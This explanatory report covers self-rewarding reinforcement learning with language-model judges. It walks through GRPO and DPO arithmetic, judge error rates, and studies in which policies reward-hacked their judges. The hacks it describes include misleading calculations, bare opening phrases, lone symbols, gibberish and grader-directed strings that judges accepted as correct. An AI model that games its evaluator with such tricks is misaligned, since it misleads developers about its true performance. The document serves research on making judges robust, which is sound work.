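# How the design of a judge prompt affects self-rewarding training and reward hacking

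## Background: how a model's verdict becomes a training reward

Self-rewarding training is a way to improve a language model with few or no human labels. The model answers questions, and a language model, often a copy of the one in training, grades the answers. The grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

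The *policy* is the model in training, and the *judge* is the model whose verdict becomes the reward. A *self-judge* is a judge that is either the policy itself or a copy of the model the policy started from. The *judge prompt* is everything the judge receives for one verdict: the instructions, the question, the answer under review and any other material. In the simplest version of the method, the judge prompt is the only description of a good answer used in training.

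### One round of training

A round runs as follows.

1. The training program picks a question, and the policy writes several answers to it. Because the policy samples its words at random, the answers differ.
2. For each answer, the program fills in a template. The instructions stay the same every time and only the question and the answer change.
3. The judge reads the filled-in prompt and writes a reply that ends with a verdict in an agreed format, such as the word "correct" or a score out of five. Some judges see two answers at once and name the better one.
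4. A few lines of ordinary code find the verdict in the reply and turn it into a number, for example 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect".
5. An update rule adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with high numbers become more probable and answers with low numbers less so.

The next round then starts with the slightly changed policy. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) trained one 32-billion-parameter model on 32 questions per step, with 16 answers to each. If a judge supplied the reward, it would give 512 verdicts per step over hundreds or thousands of steps, and nobody would read them all.

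### Two update rules: GRPO and DPO

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If a group has $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the *advantage* of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and the update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. The comparison is the whole signal, which is why, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO usually draws far more samples per question than older methods do.

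Suppose the judge accepts one answer out of eight. The rewards are a single 1 and seven 0s, so the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. The accepted answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5, and each rejected answer gets about −0.35. (This standard deviation has seven in the denominator; using eight would raise the accepted answer's advantage to about 2.6.) If the judge accepted four of the eight, each accepted answer would get about 0.94. If it rejected all eight, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

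So a rare acceptance is reinforced most strongly, and the formula has no term for whether the acceptance was right. If all eight answers to a difficult question are wrong, a judge that rejects them all produces no signal, but a judge that mistakenly accepts one gives that answer the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

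The full GRPO objective also limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and it penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes that penalty as the standard way to limit exploitation of a faulty reward. However, the penalty slows all movement away from the reference, including improvements.

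Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is preferred to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* for human preferences, but a judge can also supply the preferences. With a binary judge, an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question make a pair. With a scoring judge, one option is Yuan and colleagues' method, which samples four answers, pairs the highest-scored with the lowest-scored, and discards the pair if their scores tie. If the four scores are 4.3, 4.0, 3.0 and 2.7, the policy trains on the 4.3 answer against the 2.7 answer, and the other two go unused.

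For any answer $y$ to the question, let $s(y) = \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$. This measures how much more probable the answer is under the policy $\pi$ than it was under $\pi_0$, the model before the update. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the policy then minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy must stay near its starting point. In words, the preferred answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one. The judge's scores do not appear in the formula. Only their order survives, so a pair scored 4.3 and 4.2 counts as much as a pair scored 4.3 and 2.7.

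DPO also weights the pairs, equally at first. As training goes on, it gives less weight to pairs that the policy already ranks the way the judge did, and more to pairs that the policy ranks the other way. This is sensible when the labels are right. But when the judge has mislabelled a pair and the policy leans towards the better answer, the extra weight pushes the policy harder towards the worse one.

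### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The judge's verdict is a *proxy reward*, the number the policy trains on. The *true reward* is what the designer wants, such as a correct solution or a useful reply. Where possible, researchers measure it with a separate check not used in training. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without raising the true one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way around. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans only the other two rooms scores 0, but their true rewards are 1 and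 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it omits the kitchen. Such harmless omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomized policy is allowed, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

That theorem shows what could happen, not that a given training run will find the bad policy, and the paper calls its definitions conservative. There is also some disagreement about what counts as hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses the term only when the true reward falls below that of the starting policy. By that standard, a policy whose judge scores rise while its accuracy stays flat is not hacking. This report counts it as hacking because the designer would see rising scores that don't reflect any improvement.

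The severe cases meet either definition. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a policy with GRPO on just 320 sampled answers per run. The share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. The starting model had already learned to produce hacked answers more than half the time, so the experiment shows how fast GRPO makes an existing hack more common but provides little evidence about how a policy discovers one.

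### The error rates of a judge

A judge that outputs only yes or no can make two kinds of error, and four rates describe its behaviour. In the invented example below, the policy has generated 1,000 answers, of which 300 are correct.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 300 correct answers | 270: true-positive rate (TPR) 90% | 30: false-negative rate (FNR) 10% |
| 700 wrong answers | 140: false-positive rate (FPR) 20% | 560: true-negative rate (TNR) 80% |

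The judge accepts 410 answers, or 41%, while the policy's true accuracy is 30%. The 11-point difference is the *judge–truth gap*. About a third of the rewarded answers are wrong. During a real run, the training program reports only the 41%. Measuring the other figures requires a second, trustworthy check.

Real judges can do worse than this. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives for one language-model grader. A rule-based checker on the same set had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives.

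The damage from such errors depends on whether they are random. In the table, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. If the errors fall at random, GRPO's subtraction of the mean cancels the 0.2 that even wrong answers earn, leaving a useful difference of 0.7. This difference, TPR minus FPR, sets the speed of learning, so random errors mostly just slow it down. But if the 140 wrongly accepted answers share a feature, such as a closing line that declares the result verified, the policy can learn to produce it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states that this requires the policy to produce the pattern at least occasionally and the judge to reward it. The overall FPR of 20% does not show whether such a pattern exists.

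### What the judge knows and whether it changes

A *reference-based* judge has the correct answer in its prompt and only has to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. People use one when the correct answers are known but a simple rule can't compare them with the policy's. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but different strings. A *reference-free* judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is right. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) used a reference-free self-judge for an arithmetic puzzle and for integrals.

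Giving the judge the reference answer protects against reward hacking less than one would expect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a training run on grade-school mathematics in which a small judge (1.5 billion parameters) saw the problem, the true answer, and the policy's reasoning and response, then scored correctness from 1 to 5. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on the test set peaked early. The policy had begun to produce extra brackets and HTML tags, which the judge rewarded.

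A judge can be *frozen*, keeping the same weights throughout training, or *co-trained*, changing along with the policy. Freezing the judge fixes the reward function, but its error rates can still change because they depend on the answers it grades. Stronger models make more convincing mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement, made outside reinforcement learning, in which the TNR of a reference-free grader fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers got stronger.

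### Why train on verdicts at all

Developers have models judge their own answers mainly because the alternatives are limited. A program can check a number or run code against tests, but much of what people want from a language model can't be checked this way. Even in mathematics, the DeepSeek-AI Team left proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. Simonds and colleagues give the example of designing an M4 bolt. A person can see fairly easily whether a bolt meets its specification, but writing a program with all the design rules would take prohibitively long. Human grading is expensive, and whoever is training the strongest model has no stronger one to do the grading. A self-judge also lets a model generate its own practice questions, for which no answer key could exist.

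All this assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it. That is true of integrals, which can take ingenuity to find but only differentiation to check. It is less clear for other tasks. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish such computational problems from recalling facts and from judging aesthetic quality, for which no objective measure can settle whether the checker is right. They tested the assumption for facts by training four families of open models on invented facts. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it, as the assumption requires. But when later training replaced a fact with a new version, the models stopped giving the old answer and yet still accepted it as correct, alongside the new one, so a judge in that state would wrongly approve the outdated answer.

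Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the assumption measurable in *Mind the Gap*. Their generation–verification gap is the policy's accuracy on the answers the judge accepts, minus its accuracy on all its answers. For the invented judge in the table, 270 of the 410 accepted answers are correct, so accuracy rises from 30% to 66% and the gap is 36 points. When real models graded their own answers to mathematics problems, small models such as Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B had a zero or negative gap under nearly every method of grading, although they could solve some of the problems. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they reasoned before giving the verdict, but the gap fell to zero after a few rounds of training on their own filtered answers.

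The assumption therefore needs checking for each model and task, and it can stop holding during training. Song and colleagues note that a positive gap is certain if the judge's scores correlate with correctness across the answers the policy currently gives. Training changes those answers, so a judge that meets the condition at the first step may fail it five hundred steps later, even if the judge itself hasn't changed.

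### The judge prompt as a reward function

In reinforcement learning, a reward function takes a situation and a behaviour and returns a number. A judge prompt and the model that reads it together do the same with a question and an answer, so editing the prompt changes the reward function. Simonds and colleagues argue that this is an unreliable substitute for a formal reward function because language is ambiguous and the designer has no direct control over the words the judge samples before reaching a verdict.

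The ambiguity is easy to find in prompts from serious projects. In the DeepSeek-AI Team's prompt for comparing two chat answers, a concise answer is "clear and not verbose or excessive", and the judge should consider creativity "when needed". The judge model decides anew each time how long is excessive. Yuan and colleagues instructed their judge to draw on web search, which the model could not do. A program that called a missing function would stop with an error, but the judge still returned a score.

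The judge's verdict is sampled, so the same answer can pass once and fail the next time. Yuan and colleagues therefore graded every answer three times and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces the noise but leaves any consistent bias in place. Over many rounds, training pushes the policy toward answers with a higher probability of acceptance. If ordinary wrong answers pass 5% of the time and wrong answers in a certain style pass 30% of the time, training favors that style, even though the judge rejects most wrong answers written in it.

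Two prompts with the same intention can also define different rewards. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained their verdicts with judges that gave only the verdict. On its harder test set, weaker models became much less consistent without the explanation, while some of the strongest held steady or improved slightly. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) varied the amount of detail in the prompt for a task where the judge classified answers as accurate or not. Accuracy barely changed, from 96.6% with the basic prompt to 96.0% with the longest, but the share of errors that were lenient, meaning the judge accepted a wrong answer, fell from 81% to 52%. The basic prompt produced roughly 330 lenient errors and 76 strict ones, compared with 249 and 226 for the longest. If these verdicts were used as rewards, the longest prompt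 would reward fewer wrong answers but deny reward to about three times as many right ones.

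## Four judge prompts compared on an arithmetic puzzle

In the classification task just described, a longer prompt made the judge less lenient, but no policy was trained on the judge's verdicts. *RLSR* (Simonds and colleagues, May 2025; given this title that August) tested four judge prompts on one arithmetic puzzle, training a policy against each and using an exact checker to find out which answers were correct. Three of the four prompts ended in reward hacking.

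### The puzzle and the training set-up

In Countdown, a player combines a handful of given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Simonds and colleagues picked it because earlier work had shown that reinforcement learning on Countdown brings out reasoning in language models, and because answers are much easier to check than to find. A player might try dozens of combinations before reaching the target, but checking a finished expression only takes one calculation and a comparison with the list of given numbers.

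The policy and the judge both started as Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The judge stayed frozen while the policy trained. The judge received the puzzle and the proposed solution, without a reference answer, and had to return "correct" or "incorrect". GRPO used these verdicts to update the policy, with a batch size of 64.

The policy could write out its reasoning at length, but the judge saw only what the policy put between answer tags. Simonds and colleagues added this restriction to reduce reward hacking, because a policy could otherwise surround a wrong answer with commentary that makes it look right.

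They also measured the true reward with a formal verifier, an ordinary program that works out the expression and compares the result with the target. In the self-judging runs, they used the verifier only to measure performance. In a separate run, they used its output as the training reward to provide a benchmark. If a judge carries out the same checks as the verifier, training with either one should produce roughly the same learning curve.

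### Three prompts fail after a good start

The four prompts ranged from simple to explicit. Simonds and colleagues developed the most explicit one by repeatedly revising it to minimize false positives.

Early in training, the true-negative rate (TNR) rose towards its maximum under all four prompts, meaning that the judge caught nearly all the wrong answers. Then, under the three less explicit prompts, the policy began producing wrong answers that the judge accepted. The TNR dropped substantially, the judge's average reward diverged from the verifier's, and the final policy did poorly on the evaluation puzzles.

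Some invented numbers show how the two curves come apart. If $a$ is the policy's true accuracy, the judge's average reward is

$$a \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - a)(1 - \text{TNR})$$

Suppose the judge always accepts 95% of correct answers. With an accuracy of 40% and a TNR of 98%, the average reward is 0.38 + 0.012, or about 0.39, which is close to the true accuracy. Now suppose the policy finds a hack, so that the TNR falls to 50% and accuracy to 30%. The average reward is then 0.285 + 0.35, or about 0.64. The reward has risen by about 25 points while accuracy has fallen by 10, so anyone who watched only the reward would wrongly conclude that the policy had improved.

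Under the most explicit prompt, the TNR stayed high. The policy trained with this prompt and the one trained on the formal verifier each gained about 20% over the baseline, though it is unclear from the paper whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. Their reward curves had similar shapes, and their answers grew longer at similar rates. Simonds and colleagues attribute the extra length to the policy learning to search, which in Countdown means trying a combination, seeing that it misses the target and trying another.

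Neither the judge nor its prompt changed during a run, so the TNR fell because the policy stopped writing the kind of wrong answer that the judge caught and started writing a kind that it missed. This makes it hard to choose a judge prompt before training. All four prompts did well on early answers, so a comparison of the judge's errors on the untrained policy's answers could easily have rated the prompts about equal. The differences that mattered appeared only once the policy had trained against them.

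### What a Countdown prompt has to settle

The paper prints the four prompts in a figure, and its discussion distinguishes them only by how explicit they are. It describes the hacks generally, as "deceptive formatting and misleading calculations" that triggered false positives, and leaves examples to an appendix. The puzzle's rules are enough to work out which wrong answers a judge with a vague prompt might accept. The wrong answers below are illustrations and do not come from the experiments.

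Simonds and colleagues explain the puzzle with the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 19, and offer (7 × 3) − 2 as a valid solution. This leaves out the 5, so their version evidently doesn't require every number to be used. The Countdown checker in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, follows the same rule. It lets an expression use each number at most once, so it would give this one the full reward. Other versions of the game require every number exactly once, which would make (7 × 3) − 2 wrong and (7 × 5 + 3) ÷ 2 a correct answer.

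If the only criterion in a judge prompt is that the answer "solves the puzzle", the judge model has to select one of these rules itself, and it may not select the same one every time. If the designer wants every number used exactly once, the prompt has to specify five conditions, and omitting any one of them leaves a different loophole.

| Condition | Wrong answer that can pass if the prompt omits it | The fault |
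|---|---|---|
| The answer contains an expression | "2, 3, 5 and 7 combine to make 19" | There is no calculation |
| The expression equals the target | 7 + 5 + 3 × 2 | It equals 18 |
| Only listed numbers appear | 7 + 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 | The 1 is not on the list |
| No number appears twice | 7 + 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 | The 2 appears twice |
| Every listed number appears | (7 × 3) − 2 | The 5 is missing |

Each answer breaks only the rule in its own row, except for the statement in the top row. So even if a prompt included four of the five conditions and the judge applied them perfectly, the policy could still earn full reward every time with a wrong answer.

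Even when a judge prompt states a condition, it may not be clear which answers meet it. For example, 27 − 5 − 3 equals 19, but it joins the 2 and the 7 into 27. This passes if the prompt requires the answer to use each *digit* once and should fail if it says each *number*, though a small model might not distinguish the two wordings.

The same omission can also cause the opposite error. If the designer allows players to leave numbers out but the judge assumes they must use all four, the judge will wrongly deny the policy a reward for (7 × 3) − 2. This error is less dangerous than leniency, which rewards wrong answers. The policy can still earn rewards with answers that use all four numbers, and those are correct under both rules.

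The result also depends on whether the judge calculates the expression's value. A policy could write "7 + 5 + 3 × 2 = 19" between the answer tags, although the expression equals 18. Even if the prompt clearly states that the expression must equal 19, a judge that reads the total instead of calculating it will accept this answer. An instruction to ignore any stated total and calculate the value addresses this case because it tells the judge how to check the condition. Hiding the policy's reasoning does not, because the policy also writes the text between the tags, and the tags themselves don't restrict that text to arithmetic.

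A formal verifier needs the same decisions, but a programmer has to make them in code, where anyone can read them and they apply identically to every answer. These choices can still have surprising effects. The PyTorch checker gives 1.0 for a correct expression, 0.1 for a wrong expression inside a valid answer tag, and 0 for anything else. If a group of eight answers contains no correct expression and four of them have a valid tag, each of those four gets an advantage of about 0.94, the same as if the 0.1 reward were 1.0, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The policy learns only the format from such a group.

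### What the Countdown result can support

The experiment shows that a judge prompt can determine whether self-rewarding training works or fails. With the same model, task and training method, one prompt matched a formal verifier while the others led to reward hacking. It is much less clear why that prompt did better.

The four-prompt comparison cannot separate the effect of explicit conditions from the effects of a longer prompt or more working by the judge. A prompt that spells out more conditions is normally longer, and if it also lists checks to carry out, the judge will probably write more before it reaches a verdict. Any of these changes could help a 7-billion-parameter model avoid mistakes. One way to separate them would be to add a prompt that lists every condition but demands an immediate verdict, and another that tells the judge to work step by step without naming any conditions.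 If the second performed as well as the full version, the benefit would come from the extra working rather than the list of conditions.

Simonds and colleagues revised the winning prompt on Countdown and then reported its performance on Countdown. A prompt revised over several rounds on one task should do well on that task, so this result provides little evidence about how a similarly detailed prompt would do when first used on another task. Counting false positives also requires knowing which answers are wrong. Countdown's formal verifier can supply that information, but on a task without such a verifier, a designer would have to revise the prompt using human checking or guesswork.

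The paper mentions no random seeds or repeated runs. Repetition matters more than usual here because training can reinforce a hack only after the policy happens to produce the right sort of wrong answer, so the outcome depends partly on luck. Suppose the wording made no difference, and each prompt had one run with the same probability $p$ of ending in a hack. The probability that the three less explicit prompts fail and the most explicit one survives would then be $p^3(1-p)$, which reaches its maximum of about 0.11, or one in nine, when $p$ is 0.75. Wording is therefore the better explanation, particularly as there is an obvious mechanism for it, but the evidence is far from conclusive. Four or five runs per prompt would make the case much stronger.

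The three failed prompts all looked fine at first, so the fourth may have survived because it has no easy hack or because the run ended before the policy found one. Other forms of self-reward have failed late. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used a majority vote among the model's own answers as the reward, with no judge prompt. The model improved at first, but under prolonged training it learned to maximize the vote and its performance collapsed suddenly and completely. Some later experiments with language-model judges also found that accuracy failed to rise with the judge's reward. The Countdown paper's abstract describes self-judging as a reliable source of reward without ground truth, but its Countdown results support this for only one of the four prompts, and only for the length of the run.

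### Integrals: learning from a judge that is wrong a tenth of the time

Simonds and colleagues then moved to integrals, starting with simple problems that had known solutions. Qwen 2.5 7B again judged its own answers. Its false-positive and false-negative rates were both roughly 10%, but the policy kept improving on both the training and test problems.

This fits the arithmetic of GRPO. With a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a correct answer still earns 0.8 more on average than a wrong one. Accuracy at the start was 54%, counting answers that were right but badly formatted, so about 91% of the answers the judge accepts would be correct. The same error rates would be more harmful on harder problems. If only 10% of the policy's answers were correct, half of the accepted answers would be wrong.

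The false-positive rate rose gradually during training. Simonds and colleagues attribute this mainly to a fall in the number of true negatives, which can raise the rate even if the judge is no easier to fool. For example, if 460 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the judge accepts 46 of them, the rate is 10%. If the policy improves until only 300 answers are wrong and the judge still accepts 46, the rate rises to about 15%. The policy now makes fewer of the mistakes the judge catches, so those it misses make up a larger share of the wrong answers. This is far milder than the Countdown hacks, in which the policy adopted new wrong answers because the judge rewarded them.

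Another discrepancy shows that the judge is not always at fault when its reward differs from the measured accuracy. The judge's reward started out higher than the score on the validation problems and then grew much more slowly. This may be partly because the formal checker was too strict at the start. It marked badly formatted answers as wrong even when the mathematics was right, while the judge could accept them. At the rates above, a judge would accept about 53% of the answers from a policy with 54% accuracy, so its reward may have been closer to the truth than the checker's score. As the formatting improved, the checker's score would catch up, and some of that rise would not reflect better integration. Simonds and colleagues acknowledge that the checker's strictness also distorts the measured false-positive rate, because some of the "wrong" answers that the judge accepted were correct.

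The judge's reward should also grow more slowly because, at these error rates, each extra point of true accuracy adds only 0.8 points of reward.

### The MIT Integration Bee, with a small judge and a large one

The harder test was the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a contest for undergraduate and graduate students. The exam has 20 integrals. Most participants score between 15% and 30%, and qualifying typically takes about 73%.

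Twenty problems are too few to train on, so Simonds and colleagues generated 9,000 practice problems using their earlier method for producing variants at controlled levels of difficulty. In one experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote the practice problems, solved them and judged the solutions, with no outside tools or checks on its answers during training. It scored 43% on the exam, which the paper describes as an 8% improvement over the base model. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, scored 42%.

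The improvement is encouraging, but an exam of 20 problems measures it only coarsely. Each problem is worth five points, so the eight-point gain is less than two problems, and the lead over GPT-4o is a fifth of one problem. Scores that aren't multiples of five are presumably averages over several attempts. The researchers marked the final answers by hand to avoid penalizing bad formatting, which is sensible but introduces some human discretion. They describe the practice problems as a way around the small number of exam questions, which leaves open whether the practice problems were variants of the 20 test problems. If they were, the 43% partly reflects practice for that particular exam.

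Progress eventually levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect the cause was the frozen judge, which was still the original Qwen 2.5 7B after the policy had surpassed it, and suggest training the two together. They did not test this.

In the last experiment, GPT-4o was the judge. The policy was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that had learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model. Its exam score rose from 50% before training to an average of 67% after, 25 points above the judge's own score. The paper presents this as a weaker model supervising a stronger one. GPT-4o was weaker at solving integrals, but it could check a proposed answer by differentiating it, without solving the integral itself. Where checking an answer takes as much knowledge as producing it, there is no reason to expect a judge to raise a policy so far above its own level.

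Simonds and colleagues report that GPT-4o was also much less sensitive to prompt wording than the Qwen judge and resisted exploitation under various formulations. They conclude that small judges need careful prompt engineering while stronger ones need less. This is plausible, because a capable model can fill in an unstated condition that a small model would miss, and it makes fewer calculation errors. However, the paper gives no error rates for GPT-4o under the different prompts to compare with the Countdown curves, and the GPT-4o training run it describes used integrals and a different policy. The researchers also stopped that run while the policy was still improving, because GPT-4o had become too expensive. The run may therefore have ended before any exploitation appeared, since the three prompts that failed on Countdown had also looked sound early on.

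## How training finds the errors a judge makes

In the Countdown runs, the judge's weaknesses did no harm until the policy began to write answers that triggered them. Testing a judge on its own can show which wrong answers it accepts, but not how often the policy writes them.

### A judge that accepted empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which was ten times larger and had the reference answers. During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, about a sentence. On 5,000 new questions, 94% of the trained policy's answers were the same two-word heading, of the kind that normally introduces a worked solution, with nothing after it. Most of the others were promises to solve the problem step by step. The judge accepted about 90% of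 these answers.

The run included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but it was evidently too weak to prevent this. Language models often begin a worked solution with a phrase of this sort, so the policy probably only had to stop early a few times to be rewarded for the phrase alone.

Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such strings, some just a punctuation mark or a blank space, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 67% of the time and Llama 3 70B 81%. The proprietary models of the time did better on average (15% for GPT-4o, 12% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 6% for OpenAI's o1) but did much worse in some cases. GPT-4o, for example, accepted one of the opening phrases as the answer to 54% of grade-school mathematics problems.

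Qwen2.5-72B is nevertheless a good judge of ordinary answers. Its verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A designer who chose a judge by that figure would have had no warning of the errors that training found.

The prompt for these tests seemed to cover the problem already. It told the judge to answer "NO" if a solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous, and a heading with nothing under it is about as incomplete as a solution can be. Zhao and colleagues tried two changes. One version of the prompt left out the question, so that the judge saw only the answer and the reference. Another asked the judge to reason step by step, and the final verdict was the majority of five. These are the average FPRs of Qwen2.5-72B:

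| Question set | Standard prompt | Question removed | Reasoning and majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% |
| Olympiad-level mathematics (AIME) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% |
| Mixed subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Open questions from many fields | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% |

Removing the question from the judge prompt almost eliminated the errors in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges tend to solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution, instead of the policy's, with the reference. A judge can't do this without seeing the question. The same tendency might explain why reasoning made the judge worse on grade-school problems, which it can easily solve. Removing the question helped much less with open questions, where a judge often needs the question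 to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

Reasoning and voting together had no consistent effect. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, they raised the FPR on grade-school problems from 13% to 88%. Zhao and colleagues changed both at once, so it's unclear which was responsible. Voting is a poor defence here because it only helps when the judge already rejects an empty answer more often than it accepts it. If a judge accepts a particular empty answer 20% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it about 6% of the time, but if the judge accepts it 70% of the time, the majority accepts it 84% of the time.

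Retraining the judge worked better than any change to its prompt. Zhao and colleagues took 160,000 graded answers from an earlier project and added 20,000 fragments, each the first sentence of a worked solution, labeled "NO". A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty answers, and its agreement with people was 0.90. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in judging. The same model accepted 12.6% before this training and 1.1% after training on the 160,000 answers alone, although its worst case was still 11.5%. These tests used a fixed list of strings, whereas a policy in training would keep producing new ones.

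### Exposure

A judge that accepts nonsense does not always ruin a training run. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics using a rule-based checker and a small model that re-judged the answers the checker rejected. When the small model was an off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the policy's average benchmark score reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 with the checker alone. They then fine-tuned that judge to make it more accurate. After about 450 steps with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's ratings of the same answers fell, because the policy had started giving single symbols and long strings of gibberish as answers.

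The policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge, which is puzzling because the original judge had similar flaws. When Huang and colleagues gave such answers directly to the original judge, it accepted 24% of the lone symbols and 21% of the gibberish. The fine-tuned judge accepted 30% and 11%. Huang and colleagues guessed that their policy was not strong enough to exploit the original.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026) calls the rate at which the policy writes a pattern the *propensity*, and defines *exposure* as the propensity multiplied by the judge's FPR for that pattern. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern. The paper's figures and those below are in these units.

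Suppose a step has 256 answers, made up of 32 questions with eight answers each. In 4% of its answers the policy merely boasts about the method it used, and the judge accepts 61% of these boasts. In another 1% it announces that a proof exists without giving one, and the judge accepts 90% of these announcements. The exposures are

$$256 \times 0.04 \times 0.61 \approx 6.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 256 \times 0.01 \times 0.90 \approx 2.3$$

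In training, the judge would reward the boasts almost three times as often as the announced proofs, even though the announced proofs would look more dangerous in a test of the judge alone.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible theoretical result in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model of GRPO, a kind of answer becomes more common when it earns more than the group average, and never appears if its starting probability is zero. But the model applies one false-positive rate to all wrong answers and predicts that training succeeds whenever the true-positive rate exceeds it. The judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* easily met that condition. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) on the policy's ordinary answers was at least 0.93, so the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by at least 0.86. The policy still exploited several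 of these judges because their false-positive rate for a few unusual answers was far above the average.

### Thirty-six runs with planted patterns

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested exposure as a predictor using 14 families of empty answers, which contain no real mathematics and no final answer. Thirteen of the families came from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. They include lone symbols, random characters, bare claims of correctness, instructions addressed to the grader and opening phrases. The paper measured how often each of seven reference-based judges accepted a typical string from each family on 471 problems.

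Only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, fell into any of the families, so the researchers planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the strings. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated the percentages so that each family appeared at each percentage once. This let a pattern's propensity vary while the judge's FPR for it stayed the same. Before training began, the researchers sampled each version 4,000 times on each set of problems, measured the propensities and recorded every exposure.

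Each of the 36 main runs lasted 300 GRPO steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward. Every ten steps, a separate checker looked in each family for wrong answers that the judge had accepted. A family counted as exploited once its share of the test answers was at least five percentage points above its starting value at two checks in a row.

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, which is the product of FPR and propensity. That pattern also had the highest FPR in six runs and the highest propensity in two. In five runs, it had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

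FPR alone does better on the easier task of telling which patterns are at risk at all. In random pairs of one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the runs with the four main judges, exposure was higher for the exploited pattern 97% of the time, FPR 94% and propensity 85%. Choosing the pattern whose judge was less accurate on ordinary answers would have been right only 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. With just four judges, that figure means little by itself, but it agrees with what Huang and colleagues saw.

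The experiment also repeated their comparison, with both of their judges grading the same three versions of the policy. For the typical lone symbol, the false positive rate was 63% with the fine-tuned judge and 13% with the original. Averages over many symbols had hidden this difference. On hard questions, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run in which the original's highest exposure reached the level of the patterns exploited elsewhere. On ordinary answers, the fine-tuned judge was more accurate, at 0.979 against 0.933 for the original.

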